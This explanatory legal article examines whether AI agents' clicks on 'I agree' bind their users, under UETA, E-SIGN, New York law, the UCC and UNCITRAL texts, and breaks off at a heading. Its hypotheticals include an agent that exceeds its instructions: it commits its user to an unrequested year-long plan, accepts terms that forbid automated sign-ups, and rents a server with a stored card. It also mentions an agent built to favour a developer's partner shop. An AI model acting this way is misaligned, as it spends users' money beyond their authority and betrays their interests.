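# Can AI agents validly accept online terms for the people who use them?

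## What happens when an AI agent clicks "I agree"?

An AI agent is software, built on a language model, that carries out multi-step tasks such as using websites, with little or no human review of each step. People and companies now use AI agents to shop, book travel, open accounts and rent computing services. Nearly all of these services have terms, and signing up usually means accepting them by ticking a box or pressing a button. Whether an AI agent's click makes a contract, and with whom, depends on ordinary contract law, agency law (the rules on when one person's acts bind another) and statutes on electronic commerce, the main American ones dating from 1999 and 2000.

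Suppose Maya tells an AI agent to get her website hosted for at most $40 a month. The agent picks a hosting company, opens an account, ticks the box beside "I agree to the Terms of Service", enters Maya's stored card and takes a 12-month plan at $35 a month, or $420 in total. It receives an access key, a string of characters that lets other software run the account. Maya has not read the terms. They include an arbitration clause, which sends disputes to a private arbitrator instead of a court, and an indemnity, a promise by the customer to cover certain losses of the company, for instance if somebody sues it over what is on Maya's site. They also provide for automatic renewal and ban automated sign-ups, so the agent broke the terms by accepting them.

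The agent kept to the monthly price Maya named, but she had said nothing about committing for a year. The payments news site PYMNTS likewise points out in *Legal Context Protocol Logs the Terms AI Agents Accept* (2026) that someone who tells an agent to book a vacation for under $3,000 has approved a budget, but not every choice the agent makes within it.

An existing product can already do most of what Maya's agent did. In April 2026 Cloudflare (2026), a company that sells hosting and network services, announced that agents could open an account with it, start a paid subscription, register a domain and get an access key. The payment company Stripe vouches for the user's identity and passes along a payment token, so the agent never handles the card number. By default, Stripe also stops the agent from spending more than $100 a month with any one provider. Maya's plan is billed monthly and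 would fall under that cap, which limits monthly spending but not the number of months a customer signs up for. Cloudflare still requires a human to accept its terms of service, whereas in Maya's story the agent accepted the terms.

OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Wallet* (2026) describes a wallet that lets agents pay without seeing card details and requires a security check for every purchase. Such a check is good evidence about the payment, but as the lawyer Patel (2026) points out in *Contracting By Agent*, a payment authorization does not by itself establish that the principal agreed to all the terms attached to the purchase.

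### Four actors and two contracts

Maya is the principal, which here means the person or organisation for whom an AI agent acts, whether or not agency law applies. The developer is the company that supplies the agent. The platform is the hosting company whose terms the agent accepted. The software is the only one of the four that cannot be a party to a contract. The English law firm Cripps, in *Artificial acceptance* (2026), classes it as an instrument through which the user acts, because it has no legal identity of its own. Mik, in *A Warning on Agentic AI* (2026), endorses a similar view from the agency-law scholar Deborah DeMott, that the software is a tool that its developer made and its user deployed, and is not the legal agent of either.

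Maya already had a contract with the agent's developer before the agent visited the platform. Such contracts make the user responsible for the agent's conduct. Under OpenAI's *Service terms* (2026), updated in November, users are responsible for the actions agents take on their behalf, for oversight that suits the task and its possible consequences, and for transactions. Third-party terms may also apply to those transactions. Anthropic's terms likewise make the user responsible for all "Actions" that its services take on the user's behalf. *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents* (2025) had predicted that developers would offer agents under terms that disclaim perfect operation, as software companies have long done.

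In these clauses, Maya agrees with the developer to be responsible for what the agent does. The platform is not a party to that contract, so the clauses don't settle whether Maya ever made a deal with the platform. They mostly affect what happens after a dispute with the platform. According to the law firm Proskauer, the dispute will probably begin between user and vendor, and a user who loses may then seek compensation from the developer but face the developer's disclaimer. So if the hosting contract holds, Maya probably bears the $420 even if the agent chose badly, unless a court refuses to enforce the developer's terms or consumer law overrides them.

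The other contract, between Maya and the platform, is the doubtful one. Courts have begun to deal with related problems. According to PYMNTS's *Ninth Circuit Rules AI Agents Act on Behalf of Users, Not Developers* (2026), a US federal appeals court has treated the person who directs an AI agent into a password-protected site as the one responsible, though the ruling was about access, not contract.

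Real purchases can involve more than two contracts. Patel lists marketplace terms, payment-provider terms and rules for programming interfaces among the layers that may apply to one order. A single act could create several agreements before AI agents existed. For example, a shopper at a till often contracts with the shop and the manufacturer at once.

### Offer, acceptance and what the other side can see

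The ordinary rules of contract law apply to websites. The model instruction that Massachusetts judges read to juries, *Formation of a Binding Contract* (2024), requires an offer, an acceptance, and consideration, meaning that each side gave or promised something of value. An offer is a proposal that the other party can fairly understand will bind both sides if accepted. In Maya's case, the platform's checkout page offers a year of hosting at $35 a month on the stated terms, and the click accepts. One side promises hosting and the other promises money. The Restatement (Second) of Contracts, an influential summary of American case law reproduced in Davis's *Contracts in U.S. Common Law*, allows for mutual assent even where nobody can identify the offer, the acceptance or the moment of formation.

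Maya could have agreed to the terms even though she did not have them in mind. The jury instruction refers to a "meeting of the minds", but according to its notes, only the objective manifestation of intent matters, and intentions a party keeps private are irrelevant. Under this rule, which lawyers call the objective test of assent, words or conduct count as agreement if a reasonable observer would take them that way. For example, a person who signs a lease while privately planning not to pay has still agreed to its terms.

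The platform gets some help from the objective test, because its servers received a completed form with the box ticked, just as they would have from a human customer. But the test applies to a party's conduct, and Maya did not tick the box. Under California law, as the Ninth Circuit restated it in *Chabolla v. ClassPass, Inc* (2025), people can show assent through conduct if they intend the conduct and know, or have reason to know, that the other side may infer assent from it. Maya certainly intended the agent to get hosting, but it is less clear that she intended it to tick a box she could have guessed existed but never saw. Her conduct can be described either way, and the objective test alone is not enough to settle which description is right.

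Lawyers sort online terms by what the user has to do:

- With clickwrap, the user ticks a box or clicks a button that refers to the terms. US courts routinely enforce it. (In a stricter version, scrollwrap, the user must scroll through the whole text before the button works.)
- With a sign-in wrap, the user clicks a button that does something else, such as "Sign up", beside a notice that the click also accepts the terms. Courts enforce it if the notice is reasonably conspicuous and the user's action unambiguously shows assent.
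- With browsewrap, the site's owner treats mere use of the site as acceptance. Courts consistently decline to enforce it.

The sign-in wrap produces most of the hard cases. Katherine Chabolla bought a gym-class subscription for $39 the first month and $79 a month after that. It renewed automatically and its linked terms included an arbitration clause, much like Maya's. She passed three screens that mentioned those terms. Two of the three Ninth Circuit judges held that she had never unambiguously agreed to them, while the third would have held that she had agreed three times. Labels such as "sign-in wrap" are useful shorthand, but Goldman (2025), in *The Ninth Circuit Has a Lot to Say About Online Contract Formation*, notes that the court defined them differently from one of its own earlier cases, and he would abandon them. Maya's platform used clickwrap, so there would be little to argue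 about if she had ticked the box herself, and any doubt comes from the agent's involvement.

### Why unread terms bind people

Like most consumers, Maya did not read the terms. The American Law Institute, a private body of judges, lawyers and scholars, spent more than a decade on a Restatement of consumer contract law, and its drafters started from the finding that almost no consumers read online terms. The institute's *Consumer Contracts*, which presents the final text, adds that it is neither rational nor feasible for most consumers to learn what the terms contain. Yet courts enforce them. *Inflection Points in the Drafting of the Restatement of Consumer Contracts* (McCoy, 2025) describes the prevailing rule as blanket assent. If the business gave reasonable notice of the terms and a reasonable opportunity to review them, a customer who agrees to the deal is bound by the terms even without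 reading them. The final Restatement of 2024 keeps that rule.

Part of the reason is the objective test. A business can see that a customer clicked, but not whether they read the terms, so if the terms bound only those who had read them, every customer would have a reason not to look. Another reason is cost. A 2017 draft of the Restatement, which appears in The ALI Adviser's *Adoption of Standard Contract Terms*, compares standard terms to standard goods because uniformity makes both cheaper to supply, and customers gain from lower prices. According to the draft, courts make it easy for businesses to get their terms into the contract, and in return they scrutinize the terms more closely afterwards, striking out those that are unconscionable (grossly unfair, and obtained by an unfair process) and policing deception. Weise (2025) quotes a similar comment in the final text, which explains that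 other sections add protection because consumers often contract without appreciating the standard terms.

McCoy, who advised on the project, doubts that consumers get their half of this bargain. Courts have been reluctant to find terms unconscionable, most consumers cannot afford to sue, and arbitration clauses keep many of the others out of court.

Cripps argues that the same reasoning applies to Maya. If a seller has fairly disclosed its terms, the user need not have read them to be bound by them, and merchants should not bear the risk of a tool that the user chose and they cannot detect. Patel objects that the standard defence of unread terms is that the customer had a chance to look and went ahead anyway, whereas Maya was never at the screen where the terms appeared. Patel seems right about this difference, but it is easy to overstate, because Maya could have told the agent to stop and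 show her any terms before accepting. The claim that merchants cannot detect agents is also weaker than it sounds, since Cloudflare built a sign-up route for agents and Maya's own platform considered automated sign-ups common enough to ban.

### Four questions that people run together

The question of whether an AI agent can accept terms contains at least four separate questions, and people often treat an argument that settles one of them as if it settled the rest.

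1. Can a contract form when no human reviewed it? The platform's side of the sign-up was probably as automatic as Maya's, so perhaps no person anywhere looked at this deal before it was done. US statutes on electronic agents, the statutory term for programs that act without such review, address the point directly. For Maya, the answer decides whether there is any agreement under which she could owe $420 or insist on her year of hosting; for the platform, it decides whether an automated sign-up produces a customer at all.

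2. Whose contract is it? Something has to connect the software's click to a particular person, a step that lawyers call attribution. Cripps makes the connection simply by looking at who deployed the tool. Rida (2025), in *When an AI Agent Says ‘I Agree,’ Who’s Consenting?*, writing about European law, would generally bind the user only within the authority that the user gave, and on that view an unrequested 12-month commitment is a live problem. Maya's liability for the bill turns on this, and so does the platform's ability to hold anybody to its terms, a risk that the law firm Fenwick raises in Fenwick's *Building Responsible AI Agents*.

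3. Which terms are in it? A contract can exist without everything the business wrote. Under the rule in The ALI Adviser's draft, if the customer agrees to the transaction but some standard terms fail the test of notice and opportunity to review, the contract stands without them and the law fills the gaps. For Maya this decides whether she can take a dispute to court and whether the plan renews by itself. For the platform it decides whether the indemnity and the arbitration clause protect it against this customer.

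4. Can it be undone? Even a valid contract may give way to a rule on mistake, fraud or unconscionability, or to a statutory right to reverse an error. Maya would want to know whether she can get out of the remaining months and recover what she has paid, and the platform whether a sale that it has already begun to perform can come apart because of something that went wrong on the customer's side.

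The answers can differ within a single case. A court could hold that the click formed a contract and that the contract is Maya's, but that the arbitration clause never became part of it. She would then owe for the hosting but could still sue over it. Or the court could find that every term met the standard for notice, but that Maya owes nothing because she had authorised a monthly expense and not a year's commitment. Patel expects identity and authority to decide most of these disputes before anyone examines the terms.

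## Do US statutes let software form a contract that nobody reviewed?

Every state except New York has a statute that allows two programs to make a contract for the people who use them, even if no human reviews the deal. The statute is the *Uniform Electronic Transactions Act* (1999), or UETA. It was written by the National Conference of Commissioners on Uniform State Laws, now called the Uniform Law Commission, a body of lawyers, judges and law professors who write model laws for state legislatures to enact. Much of UETA's guidance on AI agents is in the official comments that the conference published with the text. Courts usually treat such comments as persuasive but not binding, because legislatures enact only the text.

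Many older laws required paper and ink, and UETA's drafters wanted to stop those laws from obstructing electronic business. They wrote in their prefatory note that UETA is "NOT a general contracting statute" and leaves the ordinary rules of contract alone. In the same note, they wrote that the actions of machines that people program and use "will bind the user of the machine", whether or not a human reviewed the particular transaction. That statement seems to decide Maya's case against her, but none of UETA's numbered sections goes that far.

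### Does an AI agent fit the definitions?

UETA's rules for machines apply to an "automated transaction". Section 2 defines this as a transaction that the parties carry out at least partly by electronic means, and in which no individual ordinarily reviews what one or both of them did. In the drafters' first example, only one side is automated. A person orders books from a website, and the sale qualifies because the shop's machine takes and confirms the order. In another example, both sides are automated. A car maker's computer sends an order when it receives information within pre-set limits, and the supplier's computer confirms it. Maya's sign-up resembles the car maker's order, assuming that no employee of the platform checked her application.

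Section 2 also defines an electronic agent as a program or other automated means "used independently" to start an action or respond to electronic records, in whole or in part, "without review or action by an individual". The definition depends on what a program does, not how it works, so AI agents seem to fit. Proskauer concludes that they arguably qualify. *From Chatbot to Checkout*, an analysis of shopping agents by the Future of Privacy Forum, a think tank, largely agrees and notes that the definition isn't limited to AI.

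Software can be an electronic agent even though Maya wrote its prompt. Somebody starts every program, so if that counted as action by an individual, nothing would be an electronic agent. The drafters had in mind a machine that, once a party has activated it, can deal with others "without further attention of that party".

UETA's drafters left room for courts to read the definition of an electronic agent as covering software that acts autonomously. Their comments do assume that an electronic agent can do only what its preset programming allows. That is a better objection to applying the definition to language models, since nobody wrote a script for what a model does at a checkout page. But the drafters, citing a 1996 article by Allen and Widdison, *Can Computers Make Contracts?*, thought it conceivable that within UETA's useful life machines would learn from experience and act "autonomously,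 and not just automatically". If so, they wrote, courts may construe the definition "accordingly, in order to recognize such new capabilities".

The comment is probably an invitation to include autonomous software, since section 6 requires courts to apply UETA in keeping with the continued growth of electronic commerce. But that reading is hard to reconcile with the drafters' reason for holding users responsible. They explained that a tool's user is generally responsible for its results "since the tool has no independent volition of its own". Proskauer points out that this reason would weaken if AI agents came to have something like volition. According to Mik, DeMott takes the opposite view, that a tool's capacity to operate independently makes no legal difference. DeMott's view seems better for today's agents. Maya used an agent to avoid making each decision herself, and it would be odd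 if delegating more made her less responsible.

### Agreeing to use the internet

Under section 5, UETA applies only if each party has agreed to conduct the transaction electronically. This agreement need not be formal, and a court can infer it from the parties' conduct. For example, a person who orders a book online has agreed to deal electronically about that order. But the drafters doubted that a fine-print clause about electronic notices would show agreement by a buyer who had never dealt with the seller electronically. Maya asked a program to buy a service on the internet, so she could hardly deny that she was willing to deal electronically.

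An agreement to deal electronically covers only the medium and shouldn't be treated as assent to the platform's terms. The platform's ban on automated sign-ups doesn't obviously take the deal outside UETA, because the platform wants customers to sign up online and objects only to software doing it for them.

Section 7 contains UETA's central rule, that courts may not deny a record, signature or contract legal effect "solely because" it is electronic. The drafters illustrate its limits with two exchanges of e-mails. In the first, A offers to buy 100 widgets for $1,000 and B accepts. Their e-mails satisfy the law that requires a signed writing for certain sales. In the second, A leaves out the number of widgets. That agreement is unenforceable, whether made by e-mail or on paper, because the law on sales requires a quantity.

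Signatures are slightly harder, because section 2 defines an electronic signature as a sound, symbol or process that a person adopts "with the intent to sign the record". According to the comments, a customer who clicks "I agree" at the end of an order has done this. Software isn't a person under UETA, so the agent's click can be a signature only if it was in some sense Maya's. Most online contracts don't need a signature, however, so the platform usually doesn't have to prove that anybody signed. It still has to connect the click to Maya, and the drafters note that where the law doesn't require a signature, it may be enough to show that the record is attributable to the customer.

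### Which part of section 14 applies

The first paragraph of Section 14 allows the parties' electronic agents to form a contract by interacting, "even if no individual was aware of or reviewed" their actions or the resulting terms. The second allows an electronic agent and an individual to form a contract. Under the third, the substantive law that applies to the contract determines its terms. The Massachusetts Legislature's *Automated transactions; contracts* reproduces these paragraphs word for word, and the version in FindLaw's *California Code, Civil Code* differs only in its numbering.

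Which paragraph applies depends on who acted on each side:

| Customer's side | Platform's side | Paragraph of section 14 |
|---|---|---|
| AI agent accepts the terms and orders | Sign-up software | (1) |
| Human accepts the terms and orders | Sign-up software | (2) |
| AI agent accepts the terms and orders | Employee reviews the application | (2), with the customer's side automated |
| Human accepts the terms, AI agent orders | Sign-up software | (2) for the terms, (1) for the order |

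Maya's case is in the top row. Cloudflare's sign-up route is in the bottom row.

The difference matters because only paragraph (2) gives a court something close to the ordinary objective test of assent. It covers an individual who does something that they are "free to refuse to perform" and that they know, or have reason to know, will cause the machine to complete the deal. Paragraph (1), which fits AI agents best, has no equivalent. It provides that a contract "may be formed" and removes the objection that nobody reviewed the exchange, but it contains no test for deciding when an exchange between two programs is a contract and when it is just an exchange of data.

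As far as published commentary shows, no court has clarified how paragraph (1) of section 14 applies to AI agents. The Future of Privacy Forum applies the section to shopping agents but cites no court that has done so. Proskauer wrote that it would not be surprising if a New York court found no binding authority on disputes about AI agents, because the technology is so new. The Ninth Circuit's ruling on access by AI agents did not reach the question.

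### Can intention come from a prompt?

In their comment on section 14, the drafters wrote that a contract doesn't fail for lack of human intent at the moment of formation, because "the requisite intention flows from the programing and use of the machine". This is easy to accept for the car maker, because the company decided in advance when its computer should order parts and each order carries out that decision.

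Maya wanted hosting but had no part in training her agent's model, and the developer who trained it had no intention of renting a server for her. Proskauer criticises the comment for leaving unclear what counts as programming and for seeming to assume that the programmer and the user want more or less the same thing. A developer could, for example, build an agent that favours a partner's shop even when the shop's offers are worse for the user. Proskauer doubts that this alone would shift liability to the developer, but expects larger conflicts of interest to be harder for courts.

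A court could avoid this difficulty by treating the prompt as programming. Section 2 defines a computer program as statements or instructions used "directly or indirectly" in an information processing system to bring about a certain result. Maya's instruction to get hosting for at most $40 a month arguably meets that definition, which would make her both programmer and user. But the drafters were surely not thinking of requests in plain English, and they explain in a comment that the definition concerns the functional and operating side of a system, so a court might find the argument too clever.

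Relying on use alone is simpler. A person who sends an agent to open an account on a commercial website presumably intends the usual steps, including ticking a box. This explanation works even if the developer had different aims, because the platform is relying on Maya's purpose.

Either way, the intention that can be traced to Maya covers hosting, a price of up to $40 a month and probably the acceptance of some terms, but it doesn't obviously cover a 12-month commitment. The platform could reply that customers have never needed to intend each term of a contract. That is true, and the drafters' treatment of errors gives it some support. They left an electronic agent's own mistakes largely to the law of mistake, which normally assumes that a contract exists and one side wants to get out of it. The comment on intention is therefore a good answer to the claim that software can't make a contract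 at all, but a much weaker reason for holding Maya to the full year.

### Whose act was it?

Section 14(1) of UETA applies to the electronic agents "of the parties", so a court must first find that this agent was Maya's. Under section 9, the order is "attributable" to Maya, meaning that it counts as hers, if sending it was her act. The platform may prove this in any manner, for instance by showing that a security procedure reliably identified Maya.

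According to the drafters' comments, a person's acts include those of their human agents and those of their electronic agents. They give three examples of an order that is attributable to a person:

- The person types their own name on an e-mailed purchase order.
- An employee types the person's name on the order, "pursuant to authority".
- The person's computer issues the order in their name, because they programmed it to buy goods when it receives inventory information "within particular parameters".

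The platform would compare Maya's agent to the computer in the last example. But the employee had authority, and the computer was doing what its owner had set it up to do. The drafters gave no example of an employee who orders too much or a computer that departs from its instructions. Their examples are good support for treating an agent's click as Maya's when the agent does what she asked, but they don't help much with the 12-month plan, which she neither requested nor ruled out.

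The drafters also explained that section 9 does not change the existing rules on attribution, which left some readers wondering what it was for. Braucher, in *Under the Surrounding Circumstances*, a 2007 article on electronic commerce and the law of sales, argued that the section was unnecessary. The drafters had defended it as ensuring that courts ascribe a record to the person "operating or programing the machine" and not to the machine. Braucher called this explanation silly because nobody had worried that courts would attribute a typed letter to the typewriter.

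The criticism is fair for typewriters, because the typist chooses every word. But an AI agent has both a person who operates it and a company that programmed it, and the comment mentions both roles without choosing between them. Maya is the more natural choice because she started the task, the account is for her website, and the prefatory note refers to the user. Still, the text of section 9 doesn't require a court to choose the user over the developer.

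Even if the record is attributable to Maya, its effect under section 9 depends on the circumstances in which it came about, any agreement between the parties, and other law. A court could accept that Maya is the customer named in the order and still find that the order did not commit her to everything in it.

### E-SIGN and the words "legally attributable"

Congress passed E-SIGN in 2000. Its main rule, in the U.S. Code (2011), closely resembles UETA's section 7. Under a separate subsection, a court may not refuse to enforce a contract solely because an electronic agent helped to form it, as long as the agent's action is "legally attributable to the person to be bound".

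E-SIGN has no general rule on when an action is attributable to someone. The relevant part of the statute also leaves people's rights and obligations under other law unchanged, except for requirements that something be written, signed or on paper. The platform would therefore have to show under some other body of law that the agent's click counts as Maya's before E-SIGN would stop her from objecting that a machine did the clicking.

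Proskauer thinks that a court applying this condition would have to go back to the terms of service or to general contract law. The developer's terms of service don't help, because the platform isn't a party to them. The platform's own terms might attribute every click to the customer, but they bind Maya only if she has already accepted them, which is the point in dispute. So a court would probably have to start with contract law or agency law.

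E-SIGN's definition of an electronic agent is slightly clearer than UETA's because it refers to the absence of human review or action "at the time of the action or response". Maya therefore could not argue that her earlier prompt prevented the software from being an electronic agent.

Some laws require a business to give consumers certain information in writing. Under E-SIGN, an electronic version is enough only if the consumer has first received a clear statement of their rights and has then consented in a way that reasonably demonstrates that they can open the files. If Maya's agent gave this consent, it would show that the agent could open the files, but not necessarily that Maya could. The contract would not fail for that reason alone, but the business might not have complied with the disclosure law.

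States can largely replace E-SIGN's general rule with their own law by enacting UETA in its official form, so E-SIGN's provision on electronic agents matters most in the one state without UETA. Congress does not appear to have changed the federal rule since 2000. The history in Counsel Stack's *General rule of validity* lists only the original act.

### New York

None of the nine sections in the New York State Senate's *Electronic Signatures and Records Act* (2014) has a heading about electronic agents. According to FindLaw's *New York Consolidated Laws, State Technology Law*, an electronic signature has the same validity as a handwritten one. The definition of a signature, which the University at Buffalo quotes in its guidance, again requires a person who intends to sign. New York amended the act in 2002 to make it consistent with E-SIGN.

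As Proskauer reads it, the New York act neither provides for electronic agents nor prohibits them. A New York court could apply E-SIGN's provision or look to UETA and its comments for guidance. Proskauer also quotes a New York appellate court that considered E-SIGN's equal treatment of electronic and paper contracts part of state law, even for deals with no connection to interstate commerce. Maya would probably get the same result in New York as elsewhere. Her contract would not be void merely because software made it, and a court would decide under ordinary state law whether the click was hers. The law is less certain in New York, though, because the state has no counterpart to section 14 for a platform to cite.

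### Sales of goods and the amendments that failed

If Maya's agent had bought running shoes, the Uniform Commercial Code (UCC) would also apply, because its Article 2 covers sales of goods. The UCC is a model code of commercial law that all 50 states have adopted, according to the Washington State Legislature. Section 2-204 allows the parties to make a contract "in any manner sufficient to show agreement", including by conduct. It has no special rule for machines, but UETA also applies to Article 2 sales, so the gap has little practical effect.

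The code's sponsors, the Uniform Law Commission and the American Law Institute, tried to add such a rule in 2003. For a deal between two electronic agents, the proposed section 2-204(4) copied UETA's text. For a deal between a person and a machine, it replaced UETA's "may be formed" with "is formed". Braucher objected that sellers could exploit this change by asking buyers to click on new terms after they had paid for and received a product.

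Another proposed section would have excluded from the contract any terms an individual typed in, if the individual had reason to know that the seller's software could not react to them. Braucher traced this rule to UCITA, a uniform act on software contracts that she considered biased towards producers. She also pointed out that the rule protected sellers who use software but offered no similar protection to individuals who face terms they cannot avoid.

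A proposed section 2-212 might have helped platforms that deal with AI agents. It would have attributed a record to a person if the record was the act of "the person's electronic agent", an idea that appears in UETA only in a comment. A platform would still have had to show that the agent was Maya's, and the section contained no rule for an agent that went beyond its instructions.

No state had enacted the amendments by early 2007. Legislators introduced bills in Nevada, Kansas and Oklahoma, but none got out of committee, and the amendments' sponsors later withdrew them. This made little difference for AI agents because UETA already covers deals between two machines.

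The 2022 UCC amendments are mainly about who controls a digital asset and who can transfer it. They don't provide a test for whether an AI agent's click makes a contract, although LegiPlex, a site that tracks legislation, lists artificial intelligence among the technologies covered by a New York bill to adopt them, along with virtual currencies and blockchain. The site lists an Iowa bill as similar, and that bill's title refers to the control and transmission of electronic records and digital assets.

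### Is anyone updating the law?

The Uniform Law Commission has announced no project on AI agents in its recent lists of new committees. Its *Study Committees* page includes one committee on AI, but it covers only state governments' own use of the technology. The committee's charge, which CDIA reproduces, includes matters such as procurement, audits and bias. The drafting committees in the Commission's *New ULC Study and Drafting Committees (Feb 2026)* (2026) deal with deed fraud and with pets in divorce and domestic violence cases. None of the acts that commissioners approved or debated at their July meeting concerns AI agents or electronic transactions, according to Stradley Ronon's *Uniform Law Commission Approves Four New Acts at Annual Meeting* (2026).

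A revision of UETA would also take years. A study committee usually has to recommend the project, a drafting committee has to write the revision, and at least twenty states have to vote for it at an annual meeting. Each state's legislature must then enact it.

Other reformers are moving faster, but their proposals don't set a rule for when an agent's acceptance binds its user to a platform's terms. PYMNTS's *Delaware Proposes New Legal Framework for Autonomous Agents* (2026) reports a proposal for a new type of corporate entity designed for autonomous AI agents. This could matter under UETA, whose definition of a person includes "any other legal or commercial entity". If such an entity operated an agent, a court might attribute the agent's click to the entity and not to the human behind it. According to CBS News' *Consumers need protection from AI agents, lawmaker says* (2026), Senator Mark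 Warner wants a federal registry of trusted AI agents and duties like those of a fiduciary (someone who must put another person's interests first). Such a duty would mainly affect Maya's relationship with the developer.

### What Maya can still argue

Suppose the platform sues Maya in California for the unpaid part of the $420. Under sections 7 and 14 of UETA, she can't win just by showing that the contract was electronic, that no human reviewed it or that she never knew the terms.

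She can still argue that committing her to a year was not her act. The court would have to decide that under agency or contract law, since UETA leaves attribution to them. If the court finds that the agent had authority, or that she is responsible for its act on some other ground, she can argue that the arbitration clause never became part of the contract. Section 14 contains no test for that either. In the drafters' example of a binding click, a woman clicks "agree" on a website after "having the ability to see the conditions" on using its information. The drafters did not consider whether a program's ability to see the conditions would count as its user's.

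## What do the UN texts and other countries' laws say?

The UN Commission on International Trade Law (UNCITRAL) has written a treaty and a model law that deal with contracts made by software. Like UETA, both stop a court from rejecting a contract merely because no human reviewed it. The newer text, the 2024 Model Law, also has a test, absent from UETA, for deciding whose act a program's output is.

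### The 2005 Convention

UNCITRAL's *United Nations Convention on the Use of Electronic Communications in International Contracts* (2007) contains the treaty and an explanatory note by UNCITRAL's staff. Article 12 covers contracts between a program and a person, or between two programs. A court may not refuse to enforce one "on the sole ground that no natural person" checked each of the program's actions or the resulting contract. (A natural person is a human being, as opposed to a company.) Because of the word "sole", a court can still refuse on other grounds, such as fraud. According to the note, it is enough that one of the systems can finish its task without a human, so article 12 could apply even if an employee of the platform had checked Maya's application.

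Article 12 contains no rule on whose contract it is, but the explanatory note offers some guidance. UNCITRAL rejected the analogy between a program and a sales agent, and considered that the person on whose behalf a computer "was programmed" should ultimately be responsible for any message the machine generates. This works well for the car maker in UETA's comments, whose computer orders parts, but less well for Maya, since nobody programmed the language model for her. The note's next paragraph, however, treats the messages as coming from the entity on whose behalf the system "is operated", which describes her much better. The two phrases probably seemed interchangeable in 2005, when a business that used such a system had often commissioned the programming too.

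The Convention may not apply to Maya. It covers only contracts between parties whose places of business are in different countries, and it normally applies only if the law of a member country governs the contract. It also excludes contracts for "personal, family or household purposes", even if the other side had no way of knowing the purpose. By contrast, the UN's older treaty on sales of goods can still apply if the seller neither knew nor should have known that the buyer was a consumer. UNCITRAL chose the stricter exclusion because the internet had made consumers much more likely to buy from abroad, and because national consumer laws often protect them more than the Convention would. If Maya uses her website only to display holiday photos, the Convention doesn't apply, but if she sells pottery through it and buys hosting from a company in Singapore under Singapore law, article 12 could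 apply.

UNCITRAL lists 21 parties to the Convention, including Singapore, the Philippines and Russia, although Russia applies it only if the parties to a contract have agreed to use it. Thailand, El Salvador and Iran joined in 2025. China and South Korea have signed without ratifying, and the United States, the United Kingdom and the European Union have done neither. Many other countries have copied the Convention's rules without joining. UNCITRAL (2025) counted more than 30 states that had put its substantive provisions into their own law by the time the Model Law was ready.

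### What the Model Law covers

UNCITRAL adopted the Model Law on Automated Contracting in July 2024 and published it with a Guide to Enactment, a commentary for legislators and judges. Article 1 defines an automated system as a computer system that can act "without the necessary review or intervention of a natural person". The word "necessary" matters here because many AI agents let the user watch and interrupt. According to the Guide, human oversight doesn't by itself take a system outside the definition. Maya's agent would therefore be an automated system even if she had watched it fill in the form.

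Article 1 also covers systems that operate in a "non-deterministic" manner. Such a system can give different outputs for the same input, so people can predict the probabilities of its outputs but not the output in a particular case. Language models usually work this way. A country that enacts article 1 therefore settles by statute whether the law covers these systems, which UETA leaves to the courts. UNCITRAL deliberately left out the word "autonomous", which might suggest that software has a will of its own.

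Under article 2, the Model Law applies to forming and performing contracts. It doesn't exclude consumers, so it would cover Maya's holiday photos as well as her pottery business, but consumer-protection law prevails where the two conflict. Article 3 directs courts to interpret the law with regard to its international origin and the need for uniformity and good faith. Under article 4, nobody has to use an automated system, and the law doesn't favour any particular technology.

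Article 5 repeats the Convention's rule on human review and extends it to individual actions, so neither the hosting contract nor the ticking of the box is invalid merely because no human reviewed it. Either could still be invalid for another reason. The Guide gives the example of a contract that requires a human to carry out the action. Cloudflare, for instance, requires a human to accept its terms, so if an agent accepted them, article 5 would probably not make the acceptance valid.

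Article 6 covers terms written in computer code and terms that depend on changing data. Suppose the platform supplied its terms as code and tied the monthly price to the cost of electricity. Maya could not challenge the contract on those grounds alone, but she could still argue that a term was too uncertain or had never become part of the contract.

In *From Code to Consent*, Kern writes that UNCITRAL's earlier texts don't adequately address AI's autonomy and that the Model Law is meant to fill the gap. The gap was fairly small on validity, since article 12 of the Convention already covered programs that run without human review. The earlier texts were weaker on attribution.

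### Is the user Maya or the developer?

Article 7 first applies any procedure the parties have agreed on for attributing a system's actions. For example, a manufacturer and its supplier might agree that any order with a certain digital signature counts as the manufacturer's. The parties can also agree to a procedure by joining a marketplace whose rules include one.

Maya had no such agreement with the platform before the agent's visit. The platform's terms might contain a clause attributing every click to the customer, and under the Guide an agreed procedure can apply to acts before the contract. But, as under E-SIGN, the clause binds Maya only if she accepted it, so a court should probably ignore it and move to the second rule.

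Under that rule, the action belongs to "the person who uses the system for that purpose", meaning the purpose of carrying out the action. UNCITRAL explains in the Guide that this is the person with the strongest link to the action, judged objectively. It lists five factors that may be relevant:

- who deployed the system
- who controlled its operating parameters and the action
- who benefited from the action
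- the nature and purpose of the contract
- trade usage and the parties' established practices

Maya set the agent to work on this task, although a developer that runs the agent on its own servers could also be said to deploy it. Both have some control, since the developer trained the model and decided when it stops for approval, while Maya chose the job and the price. She gets the hosting and the contract is for her website, which both favour treating her as the user. There is probably no settled trade usage yet, so that factor is neutral.

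The rest of the Guide makes it fairly clear that Maya couldn't escape attribution by proving that the developer built and ran the agent. UNCITRAL wrote the Model Law for a world in which people contract through systems that they have limited control over and that third parties operate, and the rule in article 7 does not depend on who operates the system. Maya would keep any claim she has against the developer over the agent's design or operation, subject to the developer's disclaimers.

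Maya also could not rely on her surprise at the 12-month plan. Under article 7(3), attribution does not fail "on the sole ground that the outcome was unexpected". According to the Guide, the user need not be aware of the system's individual operations, and a court need not determine the user's actual state of mind. This rule is much worse for Maya than UETA, under which she could still argue that committing her to a year was not her act.

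The words "for that purpose" may help in a more extreme case. Suppose Maya asks an agent to sort her photos, and it rents a server with her stored card because it needs more computing power. Read literally, the words don't cover the rental, because nobody used the agent for the purpose of renting a server. The platform would reply that the rental was only an unexpected outcome of sorting the photos. Maya's argument seems to fit the wording better, because she objects that the rental was outside her purpose, not only that it was unexpected. But a court would be reluctant to attribute the rental to nobody, and the developer's link to it may be even weaker than hers. The Guide has no example of this kind, and a court could decide either way.

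Under article 7(4), the legal consequences of attribution depend on other law, so a court could find that the click was Maya's without finding that she owes $420. The ordinary law of mistake still applies, and an optional article 8 deals with unexpected actions.

UNCITRAL considered adding a rule on how to determine a person's intention when a machine acts. One suggestion was to look at the system's design and the circumstances in which the person put it into operation, much like the UETA comment that intention comes from programming and use. UNCITRAL dropped the rule because legal requirements and circumstances vary so much, and left the matter to judges.

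The user may also be acting for somebody else. If Maya's employee had instructed the agent, article 7 might attribute the click to the employee, and whether the click bound Maya would then depend on agency law.

### Has any country enacted the Model Law?

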